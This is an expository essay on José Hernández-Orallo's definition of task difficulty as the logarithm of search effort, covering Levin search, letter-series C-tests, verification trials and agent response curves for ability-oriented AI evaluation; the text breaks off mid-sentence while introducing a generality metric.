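# Hernández-Orallo's definition of task difficulty as search effort

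## What the definition says and where it came from

José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Universitat Politècnica de València, defines the difficulty of a task as the logarithm of the number of computational steps needed to find and verify an acceptable policy for it. A task here is an interactive process, usually partly random, that presents problems to an agent (a person, an animal or a machine) and scores its actions. A policy is the program that determines how the agent acts, and it is acceptable if its average score is close enough to the best possible. Hernández-Orallo developed the definition in *Stochastic Tasks* (2015) and returned to it in *Cognitive Tasks and Difficulty* (2017), a chapter of the book *The Measure of All Minds*.

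Testers of human abilities normally judge a question's difficulty by how few people in a large sample answer it correctly. This method needs a population, and there isn't a sensible one for machines. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the notion of an average machine ridiculous. The stock of machines changes fast, and a programmer can write one that fails the easy questions and gets the hard ones right. Adding a thousand pocket calculators to the sample would lower the measured difficulty of long division without changing the task.

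Human success rates don't reliably show how difficult a task is for machines either. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo point out that simple programs could already do well at series completion, which is closely tied to general intelligence in people. Machines of the time struggled with distorted letters that people read without thinking. A scale that compares humans, animals and machines therefore needs difficulty values calculated from the task itself.

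### Program length, running time and search

Hernández-Orallo based the calculation on algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of an object by the programs that produce it. Its basic quantity is Kolmogorov complexity (K), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs a given string. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, use the string 1010101010101010 as an example. A program can produce it by printing "10" eight times, and a much longer string with the same pattern would need a program that is hardly any longer. The exact value of K depends on the reference machine, which is the computer or programming language used for the programs. Changing the machine shifts K by at most a constant that is the same for all strings, so the choice of machine matters much less for long strings than for short ones.

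K has two defects as a measure of effort. No general procedure can compute it, because some shorter program may still be running and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop. K also ignores time altogether, so a short program that runs for a century counts as simple. Leonid Levin's variant, Kt, deals with both by adding the logarithm of the running time:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p \text{ outputs } x} \left[\, L(p) + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \,\right]$$

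Here $L(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits, and time is the number of steps the reference machine takes, so hardware speed doesn't matter. One extra bit of length counts the same as doubling the running time.

That exchange rate comes from a search procedure that Levin published in 1973. His paper had two theorems, one about what is now called NP-completeness and one about the search. Hernández-Orallo quotes Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the field, as saying that few people appreciated the importance of the second theorem, partly because Levin gave no proof.

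Levin search looks for a program whose output passes some test, such as being equal to a given string. It works in phases, because running the programs one after another would get stuck on the first one that never halts. In phase $i$ it runs every program of length $L$ up to $i$ for $2^{i-L}$ steps, including the steps needed to check the output. If nothing passes, phase $i+1$ starts again and gives each program twice as many steps. A 10-bit program gets one step in phase 10, two in phase 11 and 1,024 in phase 20. A 20-bit program gets its first step only in phase 20.

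Suppose a program of length $L$ passes the test in $t$ steps, including the check, and let $k = L + \log_2 t$, rounded up to a whole number. The program's allowance in phase $i$ is $2^{i-L}$ steps, which first reaches $t$ in phase $k$, so the search runs through at most $k$ phases. To bound its total running time, we also need the number of steps in each phase.

Levin search assumes a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the machine always knows where a program ends. For any such language the sum of $2^{-L}$ over all programs is at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The steps in phase $i$ therefore add up to

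$$\sum_{p} 2^{\,i-L(p)} = 2^i \sum_{p} 2^{-L(p)} \le 2^i$$

and the phases from 1 to $k$ together cost at most $2 + 4 + \dots + 2^k = 2^{k+1} - 2$ steps, which is less than $2^{k+1}$.

If a 10-bit program solves the task in 1,024 steps, then $k$ is 20 and the whole search takes fewer than $2^{21}$ steps, about 2.1 million. A 15-bit program that needs only 32 steps also has a $k$ of 20, so the same bound applies. Among all the programs that would pass, the one with the smallest $k$ sets the limit, and that $k$ is Kt with the steps needed for the check included. The logarithm of the total effort is therefore at most Kt plus one.

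Hernández-Orallo gives a rougher version of the same argument. A search has to try about $2^L$ programs to reach one of length $L$. If each program is allowed $S$ steps, the search takes $2^L \cdot S$ steps in total, and the logarithm of that is $L + \log_2 S$. This is why he gives the unit of Kt as the logarithm of computational steps, even though one of its two terms looks like a length.

The search in this argument starts with no information about which programs are promising or about similar problems, so Kt measures the effort of finding a solution from scratch. A better informed search could finish far sooner.

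### Grading letter series by Kt

Hernández-Orallo used Kt to grade test questions long before the general definition existed. In 1998, he and Minaya-Collado devised the C-test (the C stands for comprehension), which he developed further in a 2000 paper. Each question shows the beginning of a series of letters and asks for the next one, as some IQ tests do. *C-tests revisited* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) reprints some of the questions. The series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9, and the answer is m, because each letter is three places after the previous one. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12, and the answer is g. Its letters alternate between two simpler series. One moves back one letter at a time, wrapping around from a to z (a, z, y, x), and the other moves forward two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

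The questions got these values without anyone taking the test. A finite series always has more than one possible continuation, and a clever subject might find a different rule that also fits. The designers therefore kept only series whose simplest pattern accounted for every letter, and for which no other pattern of similar complexity did the same. This also made the choice of reference machine matter less. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that the precaution reduced both problems but did not completely solve them.

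The test used difficulties from 7 to 14, because the designers thought anything below 7 looked trivial and found anything above 14 really challenging themselves. (*C-tests revisited* gives the range as 1 to 8, but its plot of the results runs from 7 to 14. The 1 to 8 probably just numbers the eight levels.) People's success on a question correlated with its calculated difficulty, and their scores correlated strongly with their results on a conventional IQ test. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge that the procedure was amateur.

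They also note that many difficult tasks correlate with IQ, so I would not rely much on the second finding, and they don't need to either. The first finding bears directly on the definition, because a number derived from programs alone tracked how well people did. This is encouraging, but it covers only eight levels of one kind of puzzle, and only humans were tested.

Sanghi and Dowe (2003) wrote a program that takes IQ tests through questions typed into a web page. It was an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester's work, with about 960 lines of Perl and a list of 25,143 words. Much of the code compared number and letter series with familiar patterns: arithmetic and geometric progressions, squares, cubes, Fibonacci numbers and a few hybrids. For question types that the program could not handle, Sanghi and Dowe credited it with the expected score of a random guess. It scored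 above the human average of 100 on some IQ tests, including tests it had not seen before. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, it also solved some C-test series of high complexity and could score slightly better than people on the C-test overall.

Nobody considered the program intelligent. It did well because its programmers had already found the families of patterns that such questions draw on, so it only had to search a short list instead of the space of all programs. A high Kt is no obstacle when most of the search has been done in advance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo still held that test questions were linked to the theory of induction, but they wrote that their research plan "was hit by a fatal torpedo". A specialised program can do well on a test made of one narrow kind of question, however well the questions are graded by difficulty.

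### From the task to the policy

The solution was to test agents on many kinds of task, including tasks in which they act and observe the results. The C-test paper of 2000 had already suggested giving the exercises one at a time, with rewards and penalties, so that subjects without language could take part. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter went much further with a measure they called universal intelligence. It adds up an agent's performance over all computable environments, weighting each environment $\mu$ by $2^{-K(\mu)}$ so that environments with short programs count most.

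Hernández-Orallo disagrees with the many people who saw this as an interactive version of the C-test. In a letter series, the program that generates a, d, g, j is also what the subject has to find to continue the series, so a single complexity value describes both the task and its solution. An interactive task has two programs, one that runs the task and one that acts in it, and their complexities can differ greatly.

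A video game with thousands of lines of rules is still an easy task, on any ordinary understanding, if its winning policy is trivial, such as holding down one key. The extreme cases are the tasks that Hernández-Orallo calls "heaven", where every agent does well whatever it does, and "hell", where every agent does badly. Heaven belongs at the bottom of the difficulty scale and hell at infinity, regardless of the length of the program that runs the task.

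The shortest acceptable policy need not be much longer than the task, because an agent can carry a copy of the task's rules and use it to search for good moves. Such a policy may be hopelessly slow, though. The rules of chess are short, and so is a program that plays perfectly by examining every possible continuation. Perfect chess would be an easy task if difficulty were measured by length alone, but Kt also includes a term for running time, which makes the task difficult.

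Hernández-Orallo therefore moved the measurement from the task to the policy. A version from 2014 took the shortest policy that achieves the best possible result, which had the drawback that one small slip could disqualify an otherwise excellent agent. Requiring only an acceptable result removes that problem, and adding the running time gives

$$Kt(\mu) = \min_{\pi \text{ acceptable for } \mu} \left[\, L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) \,\right]$$

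where $S(\pi,\mu)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ is expected to take per trial of task $\mu$. The formula for strings has changed in one respect only: the program must now perform well, where before it had to print $x$.

Others had already defined similar quantities. Solomonoff's "conceptual jump size" is the time it takes to generate and test a candidate solution, divided by the probability assigned to it in advance. If that probability is $2^{-L}$, the logarithm of the jump size is again length plus log time. Tansu Alpcan, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter applied Kt to optimisation problems in 2014, and also included the effort of verifying the solution. When a task involves randomness, a single good trial is weak evidence that a policy is acceptable, so Hernández-Orallo adds a term to the formula for the repeated trials needed to be confident.

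## How to compute the difficulty of a task

In a task that makes a good worked example, animal researchers show an animal two panels of dots and reward it for choosing the panel with fewer. Dolphins, sea lions, bears, elephants and pigeons have taken some version of this test. In the version that Hernández-Orallo (2018) defines in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*, each panel is a four-by-four grid with between 1 and 16 dots, and the two numbers always differ. The dots vary in size, so an agent can't always win by picking the lighter panel. A correct choice scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0.

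To calculate the difficulty of this task, we write it as a program and decide what average score is good enough. We then look for the policy that takes the fewest steps to find and verify.

### Describing the task as a program

The task and the agent are both programs for the reference machine. They share a clock, and either can send the other a signal at any time. Both can also draw random numbers. The task's random numbers determine the instance, which here means the number, size and position of the dots.

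Each trial ends with a response between 0 and 1. The agent may also receive rewards during the trial, but these need not add up to the response. In a maze, for example, an agent that walks straight to the exit needs no rewards, while a slower one may collect several without ever getting out.

Most research on learning from rewards uses a model in which the agent and the task take turns. Steps are awkward to count in this model because an agent that is only waiting still runs a few operations every turn, so the number of steps it spends waiting depends on how finely the designer divides time. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's 2010 measure, Ktmax, instead adds the length of a program to the logarithm of its slowest response time in any turn, so one slow response can determine the whole value. Ktmax was also still a measure of the task rather than the policy.

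Hernández-Orallo solves the counting problem with an instruction called sleep(t), which suspends a program until time t without adding to its step count. Suppose the task is to press a button as soon as a light comes on. One policy checks the light a million times a second, while another checks it ten times a second and sleeps in between. The second policy makes 100,000 times fewer checks and reacts at most a tenth of a second later. This lowers the difficulty by up to 17 bits, if the slower reaction is still good enough.

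### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ determines which policies are acceptable. Let $R(\pi,\mu)$ be the expected response of policy $\pi$ on task $\mu$, and let $r^*$ be the best expected response that any policy can achieve. A policy is acceptable if $R(\pi,\mu)$ is at least the threshold $r^* - \varepsilon$. Many animal studies count 80% correct as success, which corresponds to an $r^*$ of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2.

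Because $R$ is an average, an acceptable policy can fail badly on some instances. For example, a policy that was always wrong on 15 dots against 16 but right on everything else would easily pass the dot test.

Hernández-Orallo sets $r^*$ to 1 in his general definition, but uses the best achievable response for the search described below. The choice matters for a task like "hell", where every policy scores 0. If $r^*$ is 1, no policy is acceptable for any tolerance below 1, so the difficulty is infinite, as it should be. If $r^*$ is the best achievable response, which is 0 here, every policy is acceptable and hell becomes one of the easiest tasks.

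An agent can do well on the dot task without counting. It can sample random points in each panel and choose the panel where a smaller share of them lands on a dot. Hernández-Orallo found that this policy scores 0.8675 with 100 points per panel, 0.8495 with 50 and 0.746 with 10. Even a single point gives 0.575, which is better than guessing. With a threshold of 0.8, only the 100-point and 50-point versions are acceptable. If the threshold is lowered to 0.7, the 10-point version is also acceptable.

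### Scoring the policies

We score each acceptable policy with the formula for Kt, $L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu)$. The formula has no separate term for memory because a policy needs at least $n$ steps to use $n$ bits of it. The three sampling policies differ only in one number, so we can treat them as equally long. If their steps are proportional to the points they throw, the 50-point version has a better score than the 100-point version, lower by one bit.

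The best policy can also depend on how many trials the agent gets and whether it remembers earlier ones. For example, an agent might have to recite a fixed text that it sees only after each attempt. If the text is short, the best policy contains the text itself. If the text is long, an agent that starts every trial with a blank memory still needs a policy that contains the whole text in compressed form, whereas an agent that keeps its memory can use a much shorter policy that copies what it saw after the previous attempt.

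The copying policy fails the first trial and then succeeds every time. Its average is 0.8 over five trials and 0.99 over a hundred. At a threshold of 0.8, reciting the long text is therefore very difficult with only one trial and easy with five.

Allowing unlimited trials causes the opposite problem. A policy could spend millions of trials testing every possible program and then use the best one forever. Since $S$ is an average per trial, the contribution of the effort spent on those early trials would approach zero in the long run. The length term could then never exceed the length of this all-purpose searcher, however hard the task was. Hernández-Orallo first addressed this by fixing a finite number of trials. In the final definition, the time it takes to verify the policy determines that number.

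### Adding the verification trials

Suppose a policy has averaged $\hat r$ over $n$ trials, and its responses have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the average is roughly normally distributed, the true expected response lies within $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ of $\hat r$ with the chosen confidence. For 95% confidence $z$ is 1.96. To conclude that the policy is acceptable, we want this whole range to lie above the threshold, so $z\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ can be no larger than the gap between $\hat r$ and $r^* - \varepsilon$. Solving for $n$ and putting in the true average and variance gives the number of verification trials:

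$$B(\pi,\mu) = \frac{z^2\,\mathrm{Var}[R(\pi,\mu)]}{\left(R(\pi,\mu) + \varepsilon - r^*\right)^2}$$

Here $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the response from trial to trial. Verification takes longer when responses vary a lot and when the average response is close to the threshold. Halving the gap between the average and the threshold quadruples the number of trials, which adds two bits of difficulty.

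If every trial takes about the same number of steps, verifying a policy costs $S \cdot B$ steps. Putting this in place of $S$ in the formula for Kt gives the full definition:

$$\hbar(\mu) = \min_{\pi \text{ acceptable for } \mu} \left[\, L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) + \log_2 B(\pi,\mu) \,\right]$$

Hernández-Orallo gives this minimum without the restriction to acceptable policies, both in *Stochastic Tasks* and in *Universal Psychometrics Tasks*. The restriction is necessary because the gap in $B$ is squared, so a policy far below the threshold takes as little effort to judge as one far above it. Without it, a very short program that does nothing and always scores 0 would have the lowest total on most tasks. His earlier formula for Kt includes the restriction.

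The new term changes which sampling policy is best at the dot task. Each response is 0 or 1, so the variance is $R(1-R)$. The table gives the number of verification trials at 95% confidence, followed by the total number of points thrown at each panel over those trials.

| Points per panel | Score | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.8675 | 97 trials, 9,700 points | 16 trials, 1,570 points | 6 trials, 620 points |
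| 50 | 0.8495 | 200 trials, 10,000 points | 22 trials, 1,100 points | 8 trials, 390 points |
| 10 | 0.746 | not acceptable | 344 trials, 3,440 points | 34 trials, 340 points |

At a threshold of 0.8, the 50-point policy uses half as many points per trial but needs twice as many trials, so its total is no lower. At 0.7, the 10-point policy is acceptable, but it clears the threshold so narrowly that it has the highest total of the three. It has the lowest total only at 0.6. As the threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and then to 0.6, the lowest total falls from 9,700 points to 1,100 and then to 340, so the task becomes easier by about three bits and then by a little under two.

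These figures compare only three policies. A program that recognises the dots and counts them would score 1 and need very few verification trials, but it would be longer, which would increase the search effort.

### Running the search

The definition uses a version of Levin search that tests policies instead of strings. As in the original, a program of length $L$ gets $2^{i-L}$ steps in phase $i$, but it uses them for repeated trials of the task and may keep its memory between trials. This lets the search find policies that learn, such as the copying policy. Some of the candidate policies are themselves search procedures.

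After every trial, a verification routine recalculates the average and variance of the responses and calculates how many responses the formula requires. If there are too few, it runs another trial. Once there are enough, it accepts the policy if the average is above the threshold and rejects it otherwise. A policy that runs out of steps also counts as rejected, but the next phase tries it again with twice as many steps.

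If a policy always scores the same, its variance is zero. The formula would then require zero trials, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. To avoid this, the routine starts with two made-up responses, a 0 and a 1, whose influence shrinks as real responses come in.

Consider a policy of 10 bits that takes 200 steps per trial and always scores 1, with a threshold of 0.5 and 95% confidence. After three trials the routine has five responses, counting the made-up ones, with an average of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. The formula requires 6.8, so the routine carries on. After the fourth trial it has six responses and needs only 4.8, so it accepts the policy. The four trials took 800 steps, and the difficulty is

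$$10 + \log_2 800 \approx 19.6$$

if no other policy does better. A 10-bit program first gets 800 steps in phase 20, so the search takes fewer than $2^{21}$ steps.

If the best policy has the same length and speed but always scores 0.51, Hernández-Orallo gives 93 trials and a difficulty of 24.2. Applying his routine step by step gives about 140 trials and a difficulty of 24.8. With either count, the search reaches the policy in phase 25, and its limit rises to $2^{26}$ steps, about 67 million. The narrow margin therefore makes the search take up to 32 times as many steps.

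The table that contains these two cases has other errors. It lists a difficulty of 17.0 for a 7-bit policy, but $7 + \log_2 1860$ is 17.9. It also lists 97 trials for a policy that scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, tested against a threshold of 0.45, but the formula gives 384. These errors don't affect the definition, but the table's figures are not safe to reuse without recalculating them.

Hernández-Orallo proves that the search is finite if it is given the correct $r^*$ and some computable policy achieves it. That policy exceeds the threshold by the tolerance ε. Responses between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the policy needs at most about $z^2/(4\varepsilon^2)$ trials. At 95% confidence, this is 96 trials for a tolerance of 0.1 and about 9,600 for a tolerance of 0.01. Since the policy also has a finite length and takes a finite number of steps per trial, some phase will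 give it enough steps to pass. Verification can therefore add at most about 6.6 bits to the difficulty at a tolerance of 0.1, and 13.2 bits at 0.01.

If we overestimate $r^*$ by too much, the search never ends. For example, if the best policy for a task scores 0.6, but we assume an $r^*$ of 1 and a tolerance of 0.2, the search requires a score of 0.8, which no policy reaches. With a smaller overestimate, the search can still end if some policy reaches the threshold. In an unfamiliar task, we may be unable to tell whether a search will never end or just needs more time.

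### Errors in verification

A policy whose expected response equals the threshold has a gap of zero, so $B$ is infinite and no number of trials is enough to verify the policy. For policies just above the threshold, $B$ can be absurdly high. Hernández-Orallo imagines a task that gives 0 or 0.6 at random whatever the agent does, so every policy averages 0.3. If the threshold is 0.29999999, every policy is acceptable, but the formula still requires about 3.5 quadrillion trials, which adds more than 51 bits to the difficulty. He accepts this because a searcher doesn't know that all policies are equally good and has to verify one anyway. That is reasonable for a measure of search effort, but it means a tiny change in the threshold can turn one of the easiest possible tasks into a practically impossible one.

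The routine also checks its results after every trial, which makes its stated confidence too high. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains that an ordinary confidence interval is valid only if the number of observations is fixed in advance. Someone who keeps checking and stops at the first favourable result will be wrong more often than the interval implies. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reports a simulation with no real effect, in which a test with a nominal error rate of 10% was repeated after each new observation. By the 500th observation, the test had given a false alarm in 70% of cases.

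A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each number of observations, constructed so that they all contain the true value with the chosen probability. These intervals are wider than ordinary confidence intervals, so a routine that used them would need more trials.

The number of candidates is also a problem, because some bad ones will pass by luck. Phase $i$ goes through up to $2^i$ programs. Most get too few steps to finish even one trial, but the number that can finish several grows from phase to phase. In the example with a threshold of 0.5, four straight successes at the start were enough to pass. A policy that succeeds 40% of the time has a 2.6% chance of passing in this way alone.

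Hernández-Orallo points out that wrong rejections matter less than wrong acceptances, because a rejected policy gets another chance in the next phase. But bad policies also get another chance, and a single wrong acceptance ends the search. He therefore suggests running some extra trials, for instance 30, before finally accepting a policy. This filters out most of the bad policies that passed by luck, but a policy with a 40% success rate still succeeds in more than half of 30 trials about one time in ten.

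Hernández-Orallo discusses dividing the permitted error by the number of checks, a standard correction, but doesn't build it into the routine. He thinks exact stopping rules would be very hard to find and offers the formula as an approximate upper limit. Kraft's inequality could be used to correct for the number of candidates as well. If δ is the permitted probability of error for the whole search, a program of length $L$ could get a share of $\delta \cdot 2^{-L}$, and the shares would add up to at most δ. They would have to be divided again to cover repeated checks and later phases. Even without that further division, the correction for a 10-bit policy at 95% confidence raises $z$ from 1.96 to about 4.06 and adds roughly two bits to the difficulty. The errors therefore matter much more for the search, which may stop at a bad policy, than for the difficulty value of a task whose best policy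 is already known.

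## Using difficulty to build tests of ability

Most AI evaluation is task-oriented, in which a tester runs a system on a benchmark or in a competition and reports its score. This works well for systems that do one job. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) remarks that such scores often measure the researchers more than the machine, because the researchers build so much knowledge of the task into the machine. In this sense, he says, the team behind the chess computer Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov, rather than the computer itself.

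A household robot or a digital assistant must handle tasks that its makers never planned for. For such systems, Hernández-Orallo proposes ability-oriented evaluation, the subject of his survey *Evaluation in artificial intelligence* (2016). An ability is a property that lets an agent perform well across a range of tasks. Testers can't observe it directly, so they have to infer it from the agent's successes and failures. *Just aware enough* (2026), a paper on evaluating awareness in artificial systems, adopts this distinction between ability and task performance and warns that task scores alone can draw attention to isolated successes.

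Inferring ability from a test score requires a difficulty scale, because a score of 60% means little if we don't know how hard the questions were. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) prefer an absolute measure for machines because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude. Defining difficulty as search effort provides an absolute scale.

### Plotting success against difficulty

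The first step is to group the tasks by difficulty and calculate what share of each group the agent passes:

$$\Psi_h(\pi) = \sum_{\mu:\ \hbar(\mu)=h} p(\mu \mid h)\, A(\pi,\mu)$$

Here $A(\pi,\mu)$ is 1 if the agent $\pi$ performs acceptably on task $\mu$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $p(\mu \mid h)$ is the weight of the task among all tasks of difficulty $h$. Plotting $\Psi_h$ against $h$ gives the agent response curve. If no two tasks have exactly the same difficulty, every point on the curve is 0 or 1, so the tester has to group difficulties into intervals.

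Counting passes avoids averaging scores that aren't comparable. Responses might range from 0 to 0.1 on one task and from 0.5 to 1 on another. An average of the two would mostly reflect the task with the higher numbers. With a suitable tolerance for each task, a pass can mean something similar on both.

Psychologists have long used item response curves, which show how the chance of solving a particular question depends on a person's ability. An agent response curve keeps the agent fixed and varies the question. Hernández-Orallo (2017) notes in *From Tasks to Tests* that it also shows differences that a single score hides. Two agents can have equal areas under their curves even though one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. Which agent is preferable depends on what the tester wants to know.

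### Weighting the difficulties

To get a single score from the curve, the tester chooses a weight $w(h)$ for each difficulty $h$ and adds up $w(h)\,\Psi_h$. Universal intelligence instead weights each environment directly by $2^{-K}$, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts as much as 1,024 environments with 20-bit programs. In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) objects that this gives too much weight to a few simple environments, and the reference machine determines which ones are simple.

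The dominance of simple environments as a group also depends on how many there are. Suppose programs consist of four-bit characters, and one of the 16 characters marks the end. Each extra character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16. If every program produces a different environment, the combined weight of all environments of a given complexity falls by only a sixteenth per character. This combined weight must still keep falling, because the weights of all environments add up to at most 1.

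Hernández-Orallo thinks that difficult tasks should count at least as much as easy ones. An agent that passes everything up to difficulty 40 should score twice as high as one that only gets to 20. Giving every difficulty a weight of 1 has this effect, and the score is then the area under the curve. But there is no highest difficulty, so the area could be infinite.

Hernández-Orallo proves that the area under an agent's curve is finite if difficulty is the length of the shortest acceptable policy. Suppose an agent with an 80-bit program passes a task. Its program is then an acceptable policy for that task, so the shortest acceptable policy is at most 80 bits long, and the task's difficulty is at most 80. The agent therefore fails every task with difficulty above 80. Since its success rate is never more than 1, the area under its curve is at most 80. The same argument works for any agent with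 a finite program.

The tester doesn't need to know the length of the program. Whatever the agent learned before the test counts towards the length, so a large agent's limit may be far higher than any difficulty it could reach in practice.

The proof fails once difficulty includes running time. Passing a task then shows only that its difficulty is at most $L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu)$, and the number of steps $S$ can differ for every task. The exhaustive chess program, for example, can stay the same length as the board grows, but it takes more and more steps. If no other policy has a much lower $L + \log_2 S$, the difficulty rises without limit, and this short program still passes every task.

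One remedy is to shrink the weights as difficulty increases, or to test only a fixed range of difficulties. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 would be more than enough, since searching through 200-bit policies without prior knowledge is extremely hard. Another remedy is to limit the number of steps per trial. With a limit of $2^{40}$ steps, about 1.1 trillion, an 80-bit agent can't pass any task above difficulty 120.

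Hernández-Orallo also considers making speed a condition for an acceptable policy. The tester would then have to look inside the agent to count its steps, which defeats the purpose of a test based on behaviour. He notes that this isn't necessary if the task itself depends on time, because a real agent can take only a finite number of steps before the time runs out.

These arguments leave out the verification trials, which he added to the formula later. With them, a limit on steps no longer limits the difficulty of the tasks an agent can pass, because verification can take any number of trials if every acceptable policy only just clears the threshold. Requiring the agent to clear the threshold by at least 0.1 restores the limit on difficulty. At 95% confidence, verification then adds at most 6.6 bits, which raises the limit in the example from 120 to 126.6.

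### Choosing tasks and instances

The tester must also decide which tasks to use at each difficulty. Infinitely many tasks can have the same difficulty, because a designer can always add rules that don't affect the best policy. These tasks therefore can't all have the same chance of selection. Hernández-Orallo suggests applying the weights $2^{-K}$ within each difficulty. This favours tasks with short descriptions, but no longer at the expense of difficult ones. He sees the preference as an advantage, much as a game designer might aim for a difficult game with few rules. Trivial and impossible tasks lie at opposite ends of the scale, so the tester can leave both out.

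An adaptive test starts with easy questions and chooses later ones according to the agent's success. If the questions are instances of one task, each instance needs its own difficulty. This is awkward because an instance is only easy or difficult relative to a task, which Hernández-Orallo illustrates with division. Most people would find 6/3 easier than 1252/626, but if a task consisted of only one of these problems, the best policy in either case would be to answer 2 without dividing.

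Counting the steps of a division algorithm doesn't reliably measure how difficult a division is. A general algorithm may take more steps on 13528/13528 than on 1252/626, although people can easily see that the first answer is 1. People use a shortcut for equal numbers, and an algorithm could include any number of such shortcuts, so the step count depends on the algorithm. Regularity isn't a reliable measure either, because $13528^{13528}$ also repeats the same number but is no easier than other powers.

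Hernández-Orallo's solution starts from the policies that are best for the whole task. Suppose we set the tolerance so high that every policy is acceptable, and then gradually lower it to zero. At each tolerance we write down the policy with the lowest $L + \log_2 S$. This gives a list that runs from cheap, crude policies to expensive, accurate ones. The difficulty of an instance $\mu^\sigma$ is the cost of the cheapest policy on the list that handles it acceptably:

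$$\hbar(\mu^\sigma \mid \mu) = \min_{\substack{\pi \text{ on the list for } \mu \\ \pi \text{ acceptable for } \mu^\sigma}} \left[\, L(\pi) + \log_2 S(\pi,\mu) \,\right]$$

(His explanation in words goes through the tolerances from the smallest upwards, which would put the most expensive policies first. The formula is correct.)

A policy is on the list only if no policy that takes less effort to find scores as well on the whole task. This rules out a policy that only stores the answer to 1252/626. If divisions of equal numbers are common, the list may include a policy that returns 1 for them and takes little effort to find, which would make 13528/13528 easy.

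If the general division algorithm is the listed policy with the least search effort for both 6/3 and 1252/626, the two divisions have the same difficulty. Hernández-Orallo therefore offers a variant that counts the policy's steps on the instance itself instead of its average steps over the task. This variant also fits the C-test, which uses letter series. A good policy for these is a Levin search through possible patterns, and the logarithm of the steps it takes on a particular series is close to the Kt of that series.

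An instance that has little in common with the others is difficult under this definition, even if it would be simple on its own, because only a very accurate policy covers it. Some instances may have no difficulty value because none of the listed policies handles them.

The definition has a problem with the dot task. Hernández-Orallo discusses an instance with five dots on the left and three on the right. At low thresholds the simplest policy always chooses the same side, and he assumes that it fails on this instance. But always choosing right is as simple as always choosing left, and it gives the correct answer. If both policies are on the list, one or the other solves each instance, so all instances have the same very low difficulty. A tester could avoid this by treating each pair of panels and its mirror image as one instance, since a policy that always chooses the same side gets only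 half of it right. Hernández-Orallo doesn't present any version of his definition as final.

### Relating tasks to abilities

Hernández-Orallo combines two tasks to find out whether they require the same ability. In the mixture $\alpha\mu_1 \oplus (1-\alpha)\mu_2$, each trial is an instance of $\mu_1$ with probability $\alpha$ and of $\mu_2$ otherwise. If one policy can exploit what the tasks have in common, the mixture should be easier than a mixture of two unrelated tasks.

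The comparison works best with a tolerance of zero, because otherwise an agent can neglect the harder task. Suppose a policy that takes little effort to find scores 0.8 on $\mu_1$ and 0.4 on $\mu_2$. It averages 0.6 in an equal mixture of the two, which may be acceptable despite its low score on $\mu_2$.

$\mu_1$ covers $\mu_2$ if finding a policy for both takes no more effort than finding one for $\mu_1$ alone:

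$$\hbar(\alpha\mu_1 \oplus (1-\alpha)\mu_2) \approx \hbar(\mu_1) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

Hernández-Orallo's note has $\alpha\hbar(\mu_1)$ on the right-hand side, but the factor $\alpha$ must be a mistake. With that factor, if $\mu_1$ had a difficulty of 20, an equal mixture would have a difficulty of 10, even though the agent must still solve $\mu_1$.

In his example, one task contains all additions of the form 0 + x and another contains the rest. A good policy for the rest also handles 0 + x, so the larger task covers the smaller one. The reverse isn't true, because an agent can solve 0 + x by copying x.

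He also defines a distance between tasks. If $\mu_{12}$ is the mixture of the two in equal parts, the distance is

$$d(\mu_1,\mu_2) = 2\,\hbar(\mu_{12}) - \left[\,\hbar(\mu_1) + \hbar(\mu_2)\,\right]$$

The distance from a task to itself is 0. Suppose $\mu_1$ has difficulty 20 and $\mu_2$ has difficulty 12. If $\mu_1$ covers $\mu_2$, the mixture of the two also has difficulty 20, and the distance is 40 − 32 = 8. If the tasks have nothing in common and the mixture's difficulty is the sum of theirs, 32, the distance is 64 − 32 = 32. It can be larger if the agent has trouble telling the two tasks apart.

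Difficulty is the logarithm of the number of search steps, so adding difficulties means multiplying steps. A search for both policies at once would take about $2^{20} \times 2^{12} = 2^{32}$ steps. Hernández-Orallo points out that an agent may be able to search for them separately if it does the tasks one after the other and gets feedback on each. This takes only $2^{20} + 2^{12}$ steps, so the combined difficulty is barely above 20. If an agent with memory could do the same in a mixture, the distance would be about 8 even for unrelated tasks, so a small distance would not prove that the tasks need the same ability.

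A task that covers many others would make a good test of an ability. For instance, a selection of arithmetic problems would test arithmetic in general if its best policy also worked for other arithmetic tasks. Psychologists look for connections between tasks in the correlations between people's scores, whereas Hernández-Orallo wants to derive them from the tasks themselves. He doesn't calculate covering or distance for any pair of real tasks, and leaves the details to future research.

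### Measuring capability and generality

Agent response curves have had more practical use. In *Scientific Reports*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, derive two numbers from the curve. Capability is the area under it. Generality is high if the agent's successes are concentrated on the easier tasks, with few gaps among them. Writing $\psi(h)$ for the success rate at difficulty $h$ and $\Psi$ for the capability, they define

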